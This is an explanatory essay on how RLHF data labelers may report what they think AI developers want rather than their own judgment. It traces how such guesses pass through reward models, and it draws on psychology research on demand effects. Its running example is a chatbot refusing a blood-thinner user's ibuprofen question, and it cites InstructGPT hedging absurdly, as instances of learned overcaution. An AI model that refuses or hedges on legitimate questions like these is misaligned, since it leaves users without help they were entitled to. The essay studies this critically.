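# Do Data Labelers Report Their Own Judgment or What They Think the AI Developer Wants?

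## How does a labeler's answer become part of a model's behaviour?

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge the chatbots' answers, then use those judgments to train the next version. These people are called labelers, annotators or raters, and the organisation whose model learns from their labels is the developer. Some labelers pick the better of two answers, which gives a preference label. Others mark whether a text is harmful or breaks a rule, which gives a safety label. Developers often treat both as a record of what people value, but that record is accurate only if labelers report what they think. Psychologists have long known that participants in a study try to work out what the researcher hopes to see, and that some adjust their answers to fit. Labelers, whose income depends on the developer's approval, may do the same.

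In one example task, a user who is on a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. Answer A declines to give medical advice and tells the user to see a doctor. Answer B explains that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, suggests asking a pharmacist about other painkillers, and lists the warning signs that need urgent care. The labeler compares the two answers and clicks A.

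The labeler may have chosen the refusal on their own judgment, because they think it is the better answer. They may have applied the written policy, if the instructions forbid individual medical advice. Or the instructions may not cover the case, and the labeler reasoned that an AI company must be nervous about lawsuits and would want the refusal. The choice then reflects a perceived expectation, meaning what the labeler believes the developer wants where the instructions do not say. In all three cases, the stored record shows only that A beat B.

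A labeler may also click on an answer without having had an opinion beforehand. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people readily answer questions on which they hold no opinion, or form a preference on the spot from whatever cues are available. Those cues can include hints about the developer, so this case overlaps with guessing what the developer wants.

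### From the click to the trained model

The standard method for training on such labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow users' requests, then collects labelers' preferences and trains a second model to predict them, and finally adjusts the first model so that it scores well with the second.

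The process starts with written instructions. These can run to many pages and still leave the ibuprofen question open, because helpfulness and caution can conflict and someone has to decide which matters more. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents behind six families of models and found that developers rarely say how labelers should settle such conflicts. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, which set the pattern for much later work, told labelers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but later told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Answer B seems right under the first ranking, though a labeler could defend Answer A under the second. Anthropic's 2022 project mostly let labelers interpret "helpful" and "harmless".

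The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preferences also depend on context, since people may prefer a cautious answer in a safety-critical setting and dislike the same caution in casual conversation. A few projects explicitly ask labelers for their personal opinion. One of them collected the Community Alignment dataset from 3,603 labelers in five countries. However, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper that presents the dataset, notes that "preference" data is often based on an external rubric instead.

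Labelers then compare answers. InstructGPT's labelers saw four to nine answers to a prompt, scored each from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for problems such as harmful advice or violent content, and ranked the whole set. Anthropic's labelers chatted with the model, chose between two replies at each turn, and marked how strongly they preferred the one they chose. Either way, the label is relative, and Lambert stresses that the chosen answer only has to be better than the others shown, and that every answer shown may be wrong.

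Before training, the developer aggregates the labels, which loses information. A ranking of nine answers becomes 36 pairs. According to Chalkidis's survey, OpenAI dropped ties, while Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, so a hesitant choice of the refusal counted as much as a confident one. For Llama 2, Meta kept the labelers' degrees of preference and trained for a wider gap between two answers when labelers had marked a bigger difference. When several people judge the same item, the developer can use the majority verdict or keep the percentage on each side. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this choice as a separate design decision.

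The choice of labelers also affects the combined labels considerably. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the labelers with the most inconsistent answers, the majority verdict on whether a text was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This result is only weak evidence about guessing what the company wants, because a labeler who always guesses that it wants the refusal is perfectly consistent and would not be removed.

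The aggregated pairs train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model, altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and clicks is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. If they are equal, the formula predicts that labelers will split evenly. If Answer A's reward is higher by 1, the predicted chance that a labeler picks it is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted probabilities fit the recorded clicks as closely as possible.

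Suppose 100 labelers see the ibuprofen pair and 70 choose the refusal. The best-fitting reward gap is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85 in favour of refusing. Now suppose ten of those 70 preferred the helpful answer and chose the refusal only because they thought the developer wanted it. If all 100 had reported their own judgment, the split would have been 60 to 40 and the gap about 0.41. The formula has no term for motive, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.85, roughly double the one that reflects the labelers' own judgment.

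The effect extends beyond that one question. A reward model is useful because it learns which features of a text labelers tend to choose, and can then score answers no labeler has seen. If labelers keep choosing refusals on medical questions, the model may well score refusals higher on legal or financial ones.

In the last step, the language model answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward only approximates what they want and optimizing it too hard produces odd failures. Labelers take no part in this step, but their earlier choices affect the model through the reward, whether those choices reflected the developer's policy, the labelers' own opinions or guesswork.

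Many developers have simplified this procedure. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the reward with a measure of how much more likely the model is to write an answer than it was at the start of training. Training therefore makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Meta used DPO for Llama 3 and Alibaba for Qwen 2. In the refusal example, a labeler's guess about what the developer wants would still influence the model, but through one fewer stage.

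Safety labels can also be used in RLHF, but developers use them to train safety classifiers too. A safety classifier is a separate model that estimates the probability that a text is harmful or breaks a rule. The developer sets a threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores above it. Developers also use classifiers to clean training data. The safety labels can come from the same sessions as the preferences. Meta's labelers for Llama 2, for instance, recorded whether one, both or neither of the two answers was safe. If labelers mark borderline texts as harmful because they think the developer would rather err on that side, the classifier will learn to block more than the labelers themselves would.

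### Who the labelers are and how developers check them

Most large developers buy labels through vendors such as Scale AI, which recruit and manage the workers. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract, in which the vendor delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks for around $500,000. The buyer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions, spend the first weeks on calibration, and expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

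Labelers often have to pass a test before they start work. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and screened them partly on how often they agreed with its own researchers, both in flagging sensitive content and in ranking answers. Coyne reports a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports that candidates rated model answers on a five-point scale for correctness, safety, fairness and language. Only those whose agreement with expert labels reached a set threshold moved on to live work. In 2022, Anthropic instead picked productive workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace and did not filter them by agreement, hoping that variety would make up for the looser control.

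One way developers check work in progress is with gold items, which are tasks whose answers the developer has fixed in advance and mixed in with the ordinary ones. The developer may give more training to labelers who miss too many gold items, or discard their labels. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists these procedures and notes that they are limited because preferences often have no true answer to check against. A gold item tests accuracy on a question of fact, but for the ibuprofen pair, the "correct" answer is whichever one the developer chose.

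Another check is agreement between labelers. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who label almost everything "safe" will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two labelers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Say that two labelers each mark 10% of texts as harmful and agree on 90% of them. Chance alone would give 82% agreement, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, which is much less impressive than 90% sounds. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two labelers, and Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing labels and with ordered scales.

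Reviewers also audit finished work. For Llama 2, Meta had content managers read and approve the human-written example answers, though it is unclear from Meta's documents whether anyone reviewed the preference labels in the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends periodic audits and repeated calibration tasks to counter drift, which occurs when labelers' standards shift over the months.

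All of these procedures are good at catching carelessness but much worse at separating the three meanings of the click. A labeler who correctly guesses what the developer wants will pass the gold items and satisfy the reviewer, and if colleagues make the same guess, agreement will also be high. Whether that counts as a fault depends on what the labeler was supposed to report.

### How much human labels matter in 2026

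Labelers' answers shape models less than they did in 2022, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method a program checks the model's work, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution, so a labeler's guess about what the developer wants cannot affect the reward.

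AI-generated feedback has taken over part of the labelers' remaining work. Another model compares the answers, often by applying principles written by the developer, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Coyne notes that early studies found AI feedback far cheaper than human feedback and about as good or better on benchmarks. In the documents that Chalkidis surveyed, the makers of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 acknowledge that most of their training data came from models. Some recent research hardly uses labelers. For example, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) builds its reward from written criteria, an overall score and code-based checks, and uses three non-experts only for a small sanity check at the end.

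Even so, Lambert reports that professional workforces still produce data for the most popular models, and that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest ones is unknown. Human labels are hardest to replace in cases like the ibuprofen question, because no program can verify that a cautious explanation is better than a refusal. An AI judge can choose between them, but it has probably been through preference training too, in which case older human labels still influence its choice.

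Developers publish little that would settle the question. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure. Twelve of these concern how a company acquires its data, including the instructions it gives to data workers and how it pays and protects them. Companies met an average of 31% of the twelve. Google met four, Anthropic three and OpenAI one. The twelve also cover web crawling and licensed data, so they are only a rough guide to openness about labelers, but with scores this low, the leading developers are unlikely to have disclosed much about them. Disclosure is hardly better for models with public weights. As of 2026, according to Lambert, none comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

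Most of what outsiders know dates from 2022 and 2023. Among the developers of the six model families in Chalkidis's survey, only Anthropic had released preference data, about 160,000 comparisons from its 2022 project. Only OpenAI had published a complete set of labeling guidelines, written for InstructGPT. Anthropic's 2025 documents for Claude 4 still mention paying data workers to select preferred outputs but do not explain what happens to those selections.

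## When is following the developer's wishes the job, and when is it a mistake?

A labeler who picks the ibuprofen refusal because the company seems to want it may be doing the job well or badly, depending on what the job is, and developers seldom say what it is. Coyne distinguishes three roles for labelers: extension, evidence and authority. Guessing what the company wants is good work in one of these roles and a mistake in the other two.

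### Extension, evidence and authority

Under extension, labelers apply the judgment of the designers, the people at the developer who set up the labeling, to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. A labeler should answer the ibuprofen question as the designers would, so guessing what the developer wants is part of the job, as long as the guess is right. If the designers later disagree with a label, they can freely overrule it, because its only purpose was to reproduce their view. The developer should therefore pick labelers who tend to agree with the designers and drop those who disagree too often. It should ask questions such as "Which best fits company policy?" and check the answers against labels that the designers wrote. A simple majority is usually enough to settle a label, since disagreement among labelers is just error in estimating the designers' view.

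When labels serve as evidence, labelers tell the developer something it does not already know. For questions of fact, such as whether ibuprofen is risky for someone on a blood thinner, the developer should ask people who know the subject. Agreement among them suggests that they are converging on the truth, and a majority verdict is defensible. For questions about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a joke offensive, the developer needs a representative sample or people who are good at reading their community. It should keep the percentage on each side, because a 60–40 split is the answer to the question. Coyne advises against using agreement scores and designer-written gold labels here, since a population that really disagrees will score badly on both.

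When a developer wants labelers' own judgment, answers based on guesses about its wishes are poor evidence, even if the guesses are right. Suppose a developer consults pharmacists to find out whether its medical policy is too cautious, and they give the answers they think it wants. If they guess correctly, their answers just repeat the policy. The developer doesn't find out whether the policy is too cautious, and may conclude that pharmacists endorse the policy.

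When labelers act as authorities, they help decide how the model should behave. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. Their answers give the developer a reason to act because of who the labelers are, whether or not the answers are correct. No single labeler has this standing, but Coyne thinks a group can acquire it if it is a random or representative selection of the public and the developer consents to be bound by its answers. Choosing labelers because they agree with the designers would destroy the basis for that standing. The question should make the stakes clear, as in "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" Coyne treats how to combine the answers as a question of fairness and leaves it open. Majority rule is the usual starting point, though minorities may need extra weight. A labeler who votes for what the company seems to want gives the company a vote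 that belonged to the public, which makes the result less legitimate.

The roles of evidence and authority can often coexist, much as people accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because of how courts choose them. Extension and authority contradict each other. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, but Coyne allows an exception because the designers may want labelers to track an independent standard. If the company wants the answer a careful pharmacist would give, a labeler who answers based on the company's supposed fear of lawsuits has misread what it wants.

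### What four projects asked of their labelers

Three of the best-documented projects date from 2022, so they show how these roles work in practice but not how the same companies label data today.

Coyne treats OpenAI's InstructGPT as a clear case of extension. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) said they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences, since they wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. In keeping with that aim, they tested how often candidates for the labeling work agreed with them, and they graded candidates' written answers to delicate prompts, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7.

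The instructions were less consistent. OpenAI asked labelers to work out what the user wanted, and in the final evaluation it told them to settle borderline cases by their own judgment, asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The same instructions let a much more helpful answer win even if it was slightly less truthful or harmless, except in "high stakes" fields such as medical advice. For the ibuprofen pair, one labeler could take this exception as a hint to choose the refusal. Another could decide that the explanation is also the safer answer, because a user who gets no warning may take the tablets anyway.

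According to Coyne, if the instructions only ask for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, some labelers will likely apply company policy, others their own standards and others the community's, and the developer will train on the mixture. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suggests that it may partly explain why labelers so often disagree. However, all nineteen InstructGPT labelers who answered an anonymous survey agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. This is weak evidence against Coyne, because labelers who each follow a different standard could all find the instructions clear.

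OpenAI's researchers ran into one form of the problem early on, when they had labelers mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the text contained violent content or was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" to the wisdom of the crowd, so Coyne classes the project as evidence. But roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data when the researchers reviewed them, and the researchers kept those whose conversations with the model were varied and sophisticated.

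When the researchers later compared their own choices with the workers', the two agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. If the workers were supposed to extend the researchers' judgment, that would be a poor result. If their labels were supposed to be evidence of their own views, the result is hard to interpret, because the workers may have been careless or may have had different views worth knowing about. The loose instructions also left room for guessing, since a worker free to define "harmful" could still wonder what Anthropic meant by it. Coyne's objection that Anthropic diluted the workers' judgment by discussing hard cases with them in a Slack channel may be overstated, because Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and let workers report problems.

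In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that looked up evidence for its answers, on 23 written rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". They drew on research about harmful language and consulted an in-house legal expert about the rules on legal, financial and medical advice. In one task, a labeler saw a single rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and recorded whether it had. In another, labelers chose the reply they thought best.

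Coyne seems only half right to class Sparrow as evidence too, on the grounds that breaking a stated rule sounds objective. DeepMind wrote the rules, and when a rule was vague, labelers had to decide how strictly DeepMind would read it. Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that labelers sometimes disagreed about violations and that some requirements were ambiguous. The task itself also gave labelers a cue, because someone who has just spent a conversation trying to cause a violation may be inclined to report success.

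Sparrow's design is useful because it kept the rule separate from the preference. A labeler could record that the ibuprofen explanation breaks a rule against medical advice and still choose it as the best reply in the other task. Glaese and colleagues add that a developer can change how much each rule counts after collecting the labels. This isn't possible if labelers record only which reply is better.

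Meta researchers' Community Alignment project asked labelers for their individual opinions. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the team balanced its samples by age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries. At least ten people labeled each of 2,582 sets of answers, so researchers can study disagreement directly, and 44% of the labels come with a written explanation. In Coyne's terms, the labels are evidence about what people prefer. The balanced samples make them resemble authority, but the labelers don't decide anything because developers are free to ignore the dataset.

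Asking labelers for their own opinions is not enough if the answers they choose from are all alike. When the team sampled four answers to an everyday question from a typical model, the set included one reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time on average. A religious labeler who wanted some mention of faith in a reply about grief might have had only secular replies to choose from, so even a sincere choice would misrepresent her views. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%, and the team built the dataset with this kind of sampling.

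### When the company's view becomes "human values"

The most serious failure Coyne describes is misattribution, in which a developer's public account of its labels does not match how it collected them. Suppose a developer hires labelers who agree with its designers, tells them how to settle hard cases, and overrules them when they stray. This is reasonable under extension. But if the developer then says its model reflects human values, it is claiming the support of evidence or authority for its own policy.

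Choosing labelers who share the developer's view lets the developer shift responsibility to them, which Coyne compares to "agency laundering", a term from the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham. When a chatbot refuses to warn someone about a drug interaction, the developer can point to the labelers who preferred refusals, even though it chose them for that preference. Such selection is common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes screening labelers by their agreement with experts and keeping only the high scorers. This makes sense when the experts know the facts, but if the "experts" are the developer's staff and the question is about values, the remaining labelers' agreement isn't independent support for the staff's views.

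Neither 2022 paper is a clean example of the failure. Ouyang and colleagues said explicitly that they had aligned InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. They also said those preferences were influenced by who gave the instructions and by labeling being a paid job. Bai and colleagues were less careful. They headed one summary of their results "Alignment with Human Values", although the labels came from crowdworkers applying their own common sense, a few of whom did much of the work. Their mistake was to generalise from a narrow group, which a developer can do without imposing any policy.

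One argument for the broader description is that OpenAI also hired labelers it had not screened and who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did. But they came from the same vendors, and GPT-3 was much worse at following instructions. The result shows that the improvement was also obvious to labelers OpenAI had not screened, but it has little bearing on close calls like the ibuprofen pair.

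Misattribution is worse when labelers guess what the developer wants. The phrase "human values" is misleading even when labelers apply a real company policy, but at least someone at the company holds that view. If they apply an imagined policy instead, the model may learn a preference that nobody holds.

### Can a developer simply want its own policy applied?

Developers can reasonably reply that they are accountable for what their models do, so they may want labelers to apply company policy rather than their own opinions. Coyne gives two arguments on their side. A company has an interest in how its product talks to people, especially in matters of style. And extension keeps responsibility with the company, whereas the other two roles spread it and could leave nobody to answer for harm. There is also a practical argument, since a company that has taken legal advice on medical questions will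 not want 40 contractors to change its policy through their labels.

Labelers can follow the developer's wishes without corrupting the label, but only if they know what the developer's policy is. Even then, the developer would not be justified in describing the result as human values.

Suppose the developer prefers the ibuprofen explanation. Of 100 labelers, 65 prefer it too, but 30 of those assume the company is afraid of lawsuits and click the refusal. The recorded vote is then 65 to 35 for the refusal. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting reward gap is the natural logarithm of 65/35, or about 0.62 in favour of the refusal. If everyone had reported their own judgment, the gap would have been the same size in favour of the explanation. The reward model therefore learns to score the refusal higher, even though the developer and most of the labelers preferred the explanation.

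Accountability gives the developer no reason to want that outcome. Those 30 labels are errors by the developer's own standard. A gold item might catch them, but only if the designers had thought to write one for this kind of question, in which case they could have put the answer in the instructions.

A labeler's sensible guess about what the developer wants can easily be wrong. For InstructGPT, OpenAI put helpfulness first only while collecting training data, so a labeler who assumed that an AI company must want caution would have been wrong at that stage but broadly right in the final evaluation.

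Labelers can also take a real instruction too far. OpenAI told its labelers to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty, and the trained model sometimes hedged absurdly. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that labelers tended to reward hedging and that the reward model learned to do the same. They chose the example by hand and did not measure how often the problem occurred, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, labelers taught the model something the developer did not want by following the developer's wishes.

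Coyne proposes assigning roles question by question, because one project can involve several kinds of judgment. Whether a medication dose is correct calls for evidence from people who know. A chatbot's tone is mostly the company's business, so extension suits it. Whether a word is offensive depends on the community. Coyne favours authority for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election, because refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy even where the facts are clear.

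The ibuprofen pair mixes several of these. Pharmacists can judge whether the stated risk is real, and the company can decide how formal the reply should sound. It is harder to decide whether a chatbot should give this kind of advice at all, because reasonable people disagree and no outside standard settles it. Coyne would accept either extension or authority for that question. Asking labelers separately about the policy and about their own view would keep the two answers distinct. Someone must still decide how much each answer counts when they conflict, and Coyne concedes that this decision raises the choice between the three roles again.

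### What published behaviour documents change

Some developers now publish documents that set out how their models should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Publishing such a document makes it harder to attribute the policy to someone else, since anyone can see that the company wrote it. It can also reduce labelers' guessing about what the developer wants, provided that they work from the document or from instructions that follow it closely. Outsiders usually cannot check whether they do, because developers rarely publish the labelers' instructions.

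In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

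Labelers who work from broad values have more to interpret. Coyne observes that specific principles convey some of the designers' preferences, while a thin one such as "avoid harmfulness" conveys hardly any. More then depends on the labeler or AI judge who applies it. In the ibuprofen case, the explanation seems to serve human agency better because it helps the user make an informed choice, but a nervous labeler could still cite harm minimisation to support the refusal. Neither value settles whether the labeler should weigh the two personally or predict how OpenAI would weigh them.

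Worked examples could fill that gap if they covered the hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not show what OpenAI wants when a decision is difficult. Mowshowitz also found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice, so the change for labelers, if they use the Spec at all, may be modest. Much of the detail that OpenAI removed concerned style, where a wrong guess does less damage than on a medical question.

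Detailed rules have drawbacks too. Glaese and colleagues thought specific rules were easier for labelers to apply, but that one person could keep only a handful in mind, and they never asked anyone to judge more than five at once. Broad values are easier to remember and may improve labelers' guesses when they do guess. For example, a labeler who has read that OpenAI wants to support people's ability to choose for themselves has reason to doubt that it would want the ibuprofen refusal.

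Researchers have been slow to test which effect is stronger. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how different instructions change the labels and the resulting model. Four years later, Coyne was still asking how much instructions affect how labelers approach their task.

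## What do research participants do when they guess what is wanted, and how much do their answers change?

Researchers know much more about the guesses of participants in psychology and economics studies than about those of labelers. Much of the research on participants goes back to Martin Orne, who studied hypnosis at Harvard Medical School and wanted to know whether hypnotised people are unusually obedient. To test that, he needed a task that fully awake people would refuse or soon give up.

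In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) describes failing to find a task that participants would refuse or soon quit. In one trial, each participant received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, and each sheet required 224 additions. The experimenter took away the participant's watch, promised to return eventually, and gave up waiting for the participant to stop after five and a half hours. Orne's team then made the work obviously pointless by having participants pick up a card after each sheet that told them to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next one. Participants still tended to keep going for several hours, and afterwards they explained the task as an endurance test or something similar.

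Orne also asked some acquaintances to do him a favour and, when they agreed, told them to do five push-ups. They typically asked "Why?" He told another group to do the same after they had agreed to take part in a short experiment, and they typically asked "Where?"

These were informal trials with three or four people in each group. They showed that participants would do pointless sums on request, but not that they would report opinions they didn't hold. But Orne's explanation for the obedience covers opinions too. He thought that participants, especially students, try to be a "good subject" ("subject" is the older word for a participant) because they believe in science and want the study to succeed. Many asked him afterwards whether they had ruined the experiment. A good subject works out what the researcher hopes to show and helps to show it.

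Orne called the cues that participants use to guess what a researcher wants "demand characteristics". They include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the researcher's manner, the room and the procedure. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the researcher expects a change.

One of Orne's experiments tested whether such cues have an effect on their own. Other researchers had reported that people deprived of sights and sounds for hours began to think and perceive differently. Orne's team left participants for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, so they experienced little deprivation. One group had signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button. The other ten participants had no button and were told they were only a comparison group. The groups differed in the direction Orne predicted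 on 13 of 14 measures, although only six of the differences were statistically significant, even by a lenient test. Safety labeling may involve similar cues. Labelers who see content warnings and a counselling number at the start of a project learn something about the texts before they read any.

### Four roles, and some effects that look similar

Later psychologists described four roles that participants may adopt. The good participant tries to confirm the hypothesis. The faithful participant follows the instructions and answers honestly, even after guessing the purpose. The negativistic participant tries to spoil the result. The apprehensive participant worries about what the researcher will think of them, a worry that the psychologist Milton Rosenberg called evaluation apprehension.

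The same person can move between these roles. Orne suspected that students help most when a cue is effective but not obvious. Once they are fully aware of what the researcher expects, they "lean over backwards to be honest" and may overcorrect. In *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, Orne (1969) adds that people who feel judged try mainly to look good, and that the wish to help the study matters more when their image is not at stake.

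In the ibuprofen example, a good participant would choose the refusal if they thought the company wanted it. An apprehensive one might choose it to avoid seeming reckless. A faithful labeler who preferred the explanation would choose it, and so might a negativistic labeler annoyed by the company's supposed caution.

Researchers' expectations can also change results, even if participants guess nothing. In *People studying people*, Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997) call this an expectancy effect when the researcher unintentionally treats participants in a way that makes the expected result more likely. In one early experiment, student experimenters asked people to rate how successful the person in a photograph looked. Experimenters who expected high ratings tended to get higher ratings than those who expected low ones. In another, twelve students taught rats to run a maze. Half believed their rats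 came from a bright strain, and those rats learned better, although Rosenthal had assigned the animals at random. Rats can't guess a hypothesis, so the students presumably handled or trained them differently.

Rosnow and Rosenthal report a median effect of 0.70 standard deviations across eight areas of research, based on 345 studies. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, and psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The area averages ranged from 0.14 for laboratory interviews to 1.73 for animal learning. The average was 0.55 for tasks such as judging people from photographs, which are closer to labeling.

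These figures include the effects of anything the researcher did differently, such as giving a promising pupil more attention, so they don't show how much guessing alone changes people's responses. Labelers who work online from written instructions have less contact with the people who want the data, though staff who answer questions in a shared chat room could still convey what they expect.

Several other habits can produce the same label even when the labeler has no belief about what the developer wants. Social desirability bias is a preference for answers that sound moral or respectable, whatever the researcher is trying to find. Acquiescence is a habit of agreeing, so a labeler asked "Is this text harmful?" tends to click yes. A labeler making little effort may choose the answer on the left without reading either one.

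The desire to look good may work against a demand effect. Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, describe an experiment in which Nichols and Maner told participants the hypothesis at the start. Participants who scored higher on a measure of social desirability were less likely to go along with it. Such a measure could therefore miss participants who try to please the researcher.

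### From a cue to a changed answer

A participant's guess changes their answer only if they notice a cue, form a belief about what the researcher wants, and are willing and able to act on it. A labeler might notice that the guidelines discuss harm at much greater length than helpfulness, and conclude that the company likes refusals. They would then decide whether to choose refusals. Ability matters because some responses are hard to change at will. Most people can give a stranger ten cents more if they want to, but they may not be able to react any faster.

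De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, turned this idea into a simple model. A participant chooses an action $a$, such as an amount of money to give away, to maximise

$$U(a) = v(a) + \varphi\, a\, E[h]$$

Here $v(a)$ is how much the participant values the action for its own sake. The variable $h$ is 1 if the researcher wants a high number and −1 if the researcher wants a low one, and $E[h]$ is the participant's best guess of $h$. A participant who is 75% sure that the researcher wants a high number has an $E[h]$ of 0.5. The weight $\varphi$ is how much the participant cares about pleasing the researcher.

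Suppose that the participant would choose $a^*$ if left alone, and that their satisfaction falls by $\frac{k}{2}(a-a^*)^2$ as they move away from it. Setting the derivative of $U$ to zero gives

$$a = a^* + \frac{\varphi\, E[h]}{k}$$

The participant's answer does not change if they have no idea which answer the researcher wants, or don't care. It changes less when $k$ is large, meaning that the participant is more reluctant to depart from their own preference. If $\varphi$ is negative, the answer moves away from what the researcher seems to want.

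Corneille and Lush divide up the possibilities in a similar way. Participants may know the hypothesis, be mistaken about it, or have none in mind, and they may want to comply or resist. Corneille and Lush add that $a^*$ itself can change, which the formula leaves out. Some participants fake the expected response, some imagine it, and some come to have the experience that the situation seems to call for. In the rubber hand illusion, one of their examples, people watch a brush stroke a fake hand while another brush strokes their own hidden hand, and then report that the fake hand feels like theirs. Some of them may really feel this partly because they have worked out that they are expected to.

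Orne reported that beliefs about a study can change bodily reactions too. He and Gustafson tested students on a lie detector that measured how strongly their skin reacted when they heard a number they were trying to keep secret. They told one group that only habitual liars could fool the machine, so these students presumably wanted to be caught. They told the other group that highly intelligent and mature people could fool it. After the first round, the experimenter told randomly chosen students in each group that the machine had caught them and told the rest that it had not. In the second round, students who had got the result they wanted reacted less strongly, whichever result that was. This is good evidence that expectations can change more than what people choose to say, although the experiment did not measure opinions.

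If the same thing happens to labelers, someone who expects the company to find the ibuprofen explanation reckless may start to find it reckless too. They would then sincerely choose the refusal, and would deny having guessed what the company wanted.

A participant's denial is poor evidence that they didn't know the hypothesis. None of Nichols and Maner's participants admitted afterwards to knowing it, even though the researchers had told them what it was. Orne described a "pact of ignorance" in which the participant wants their answers to count and the researcher doesn't want to throw them away, so neither inquires closely into what the participant knew. Admissions can also mislead, because participants may work out the hypothesis by observing their own behaviour. Orne acknowledged this possibility in one of his hypnosis studies, where the effect appeared only in people who could state the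 hypothesis.

### How far answers move

The largest set of experiments comes from de Quidt and colleagues, who recruited about 19,000 people online for eleven standard tasks. The tasks included dividing money with a stranger, choosing how much to invest, and pressing two keys as often as possible in ten minutes. The researchers used demand treatments, which are deliberate statements of what the researcher expects. The weak version began "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will". In the money-dividing task, for example, one random group read that they would give more than they normally would, and another read that they would give less.

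The average gap between the "more" and "less" groups was 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The largest gap, 0.29 standard deviations, came from a game in which people decided how much money to return to a partner who had trusted them with it. Each gap combines the effects of two opposite cues, so if both cues work equally well, one cue alone moves answers by about half as much.

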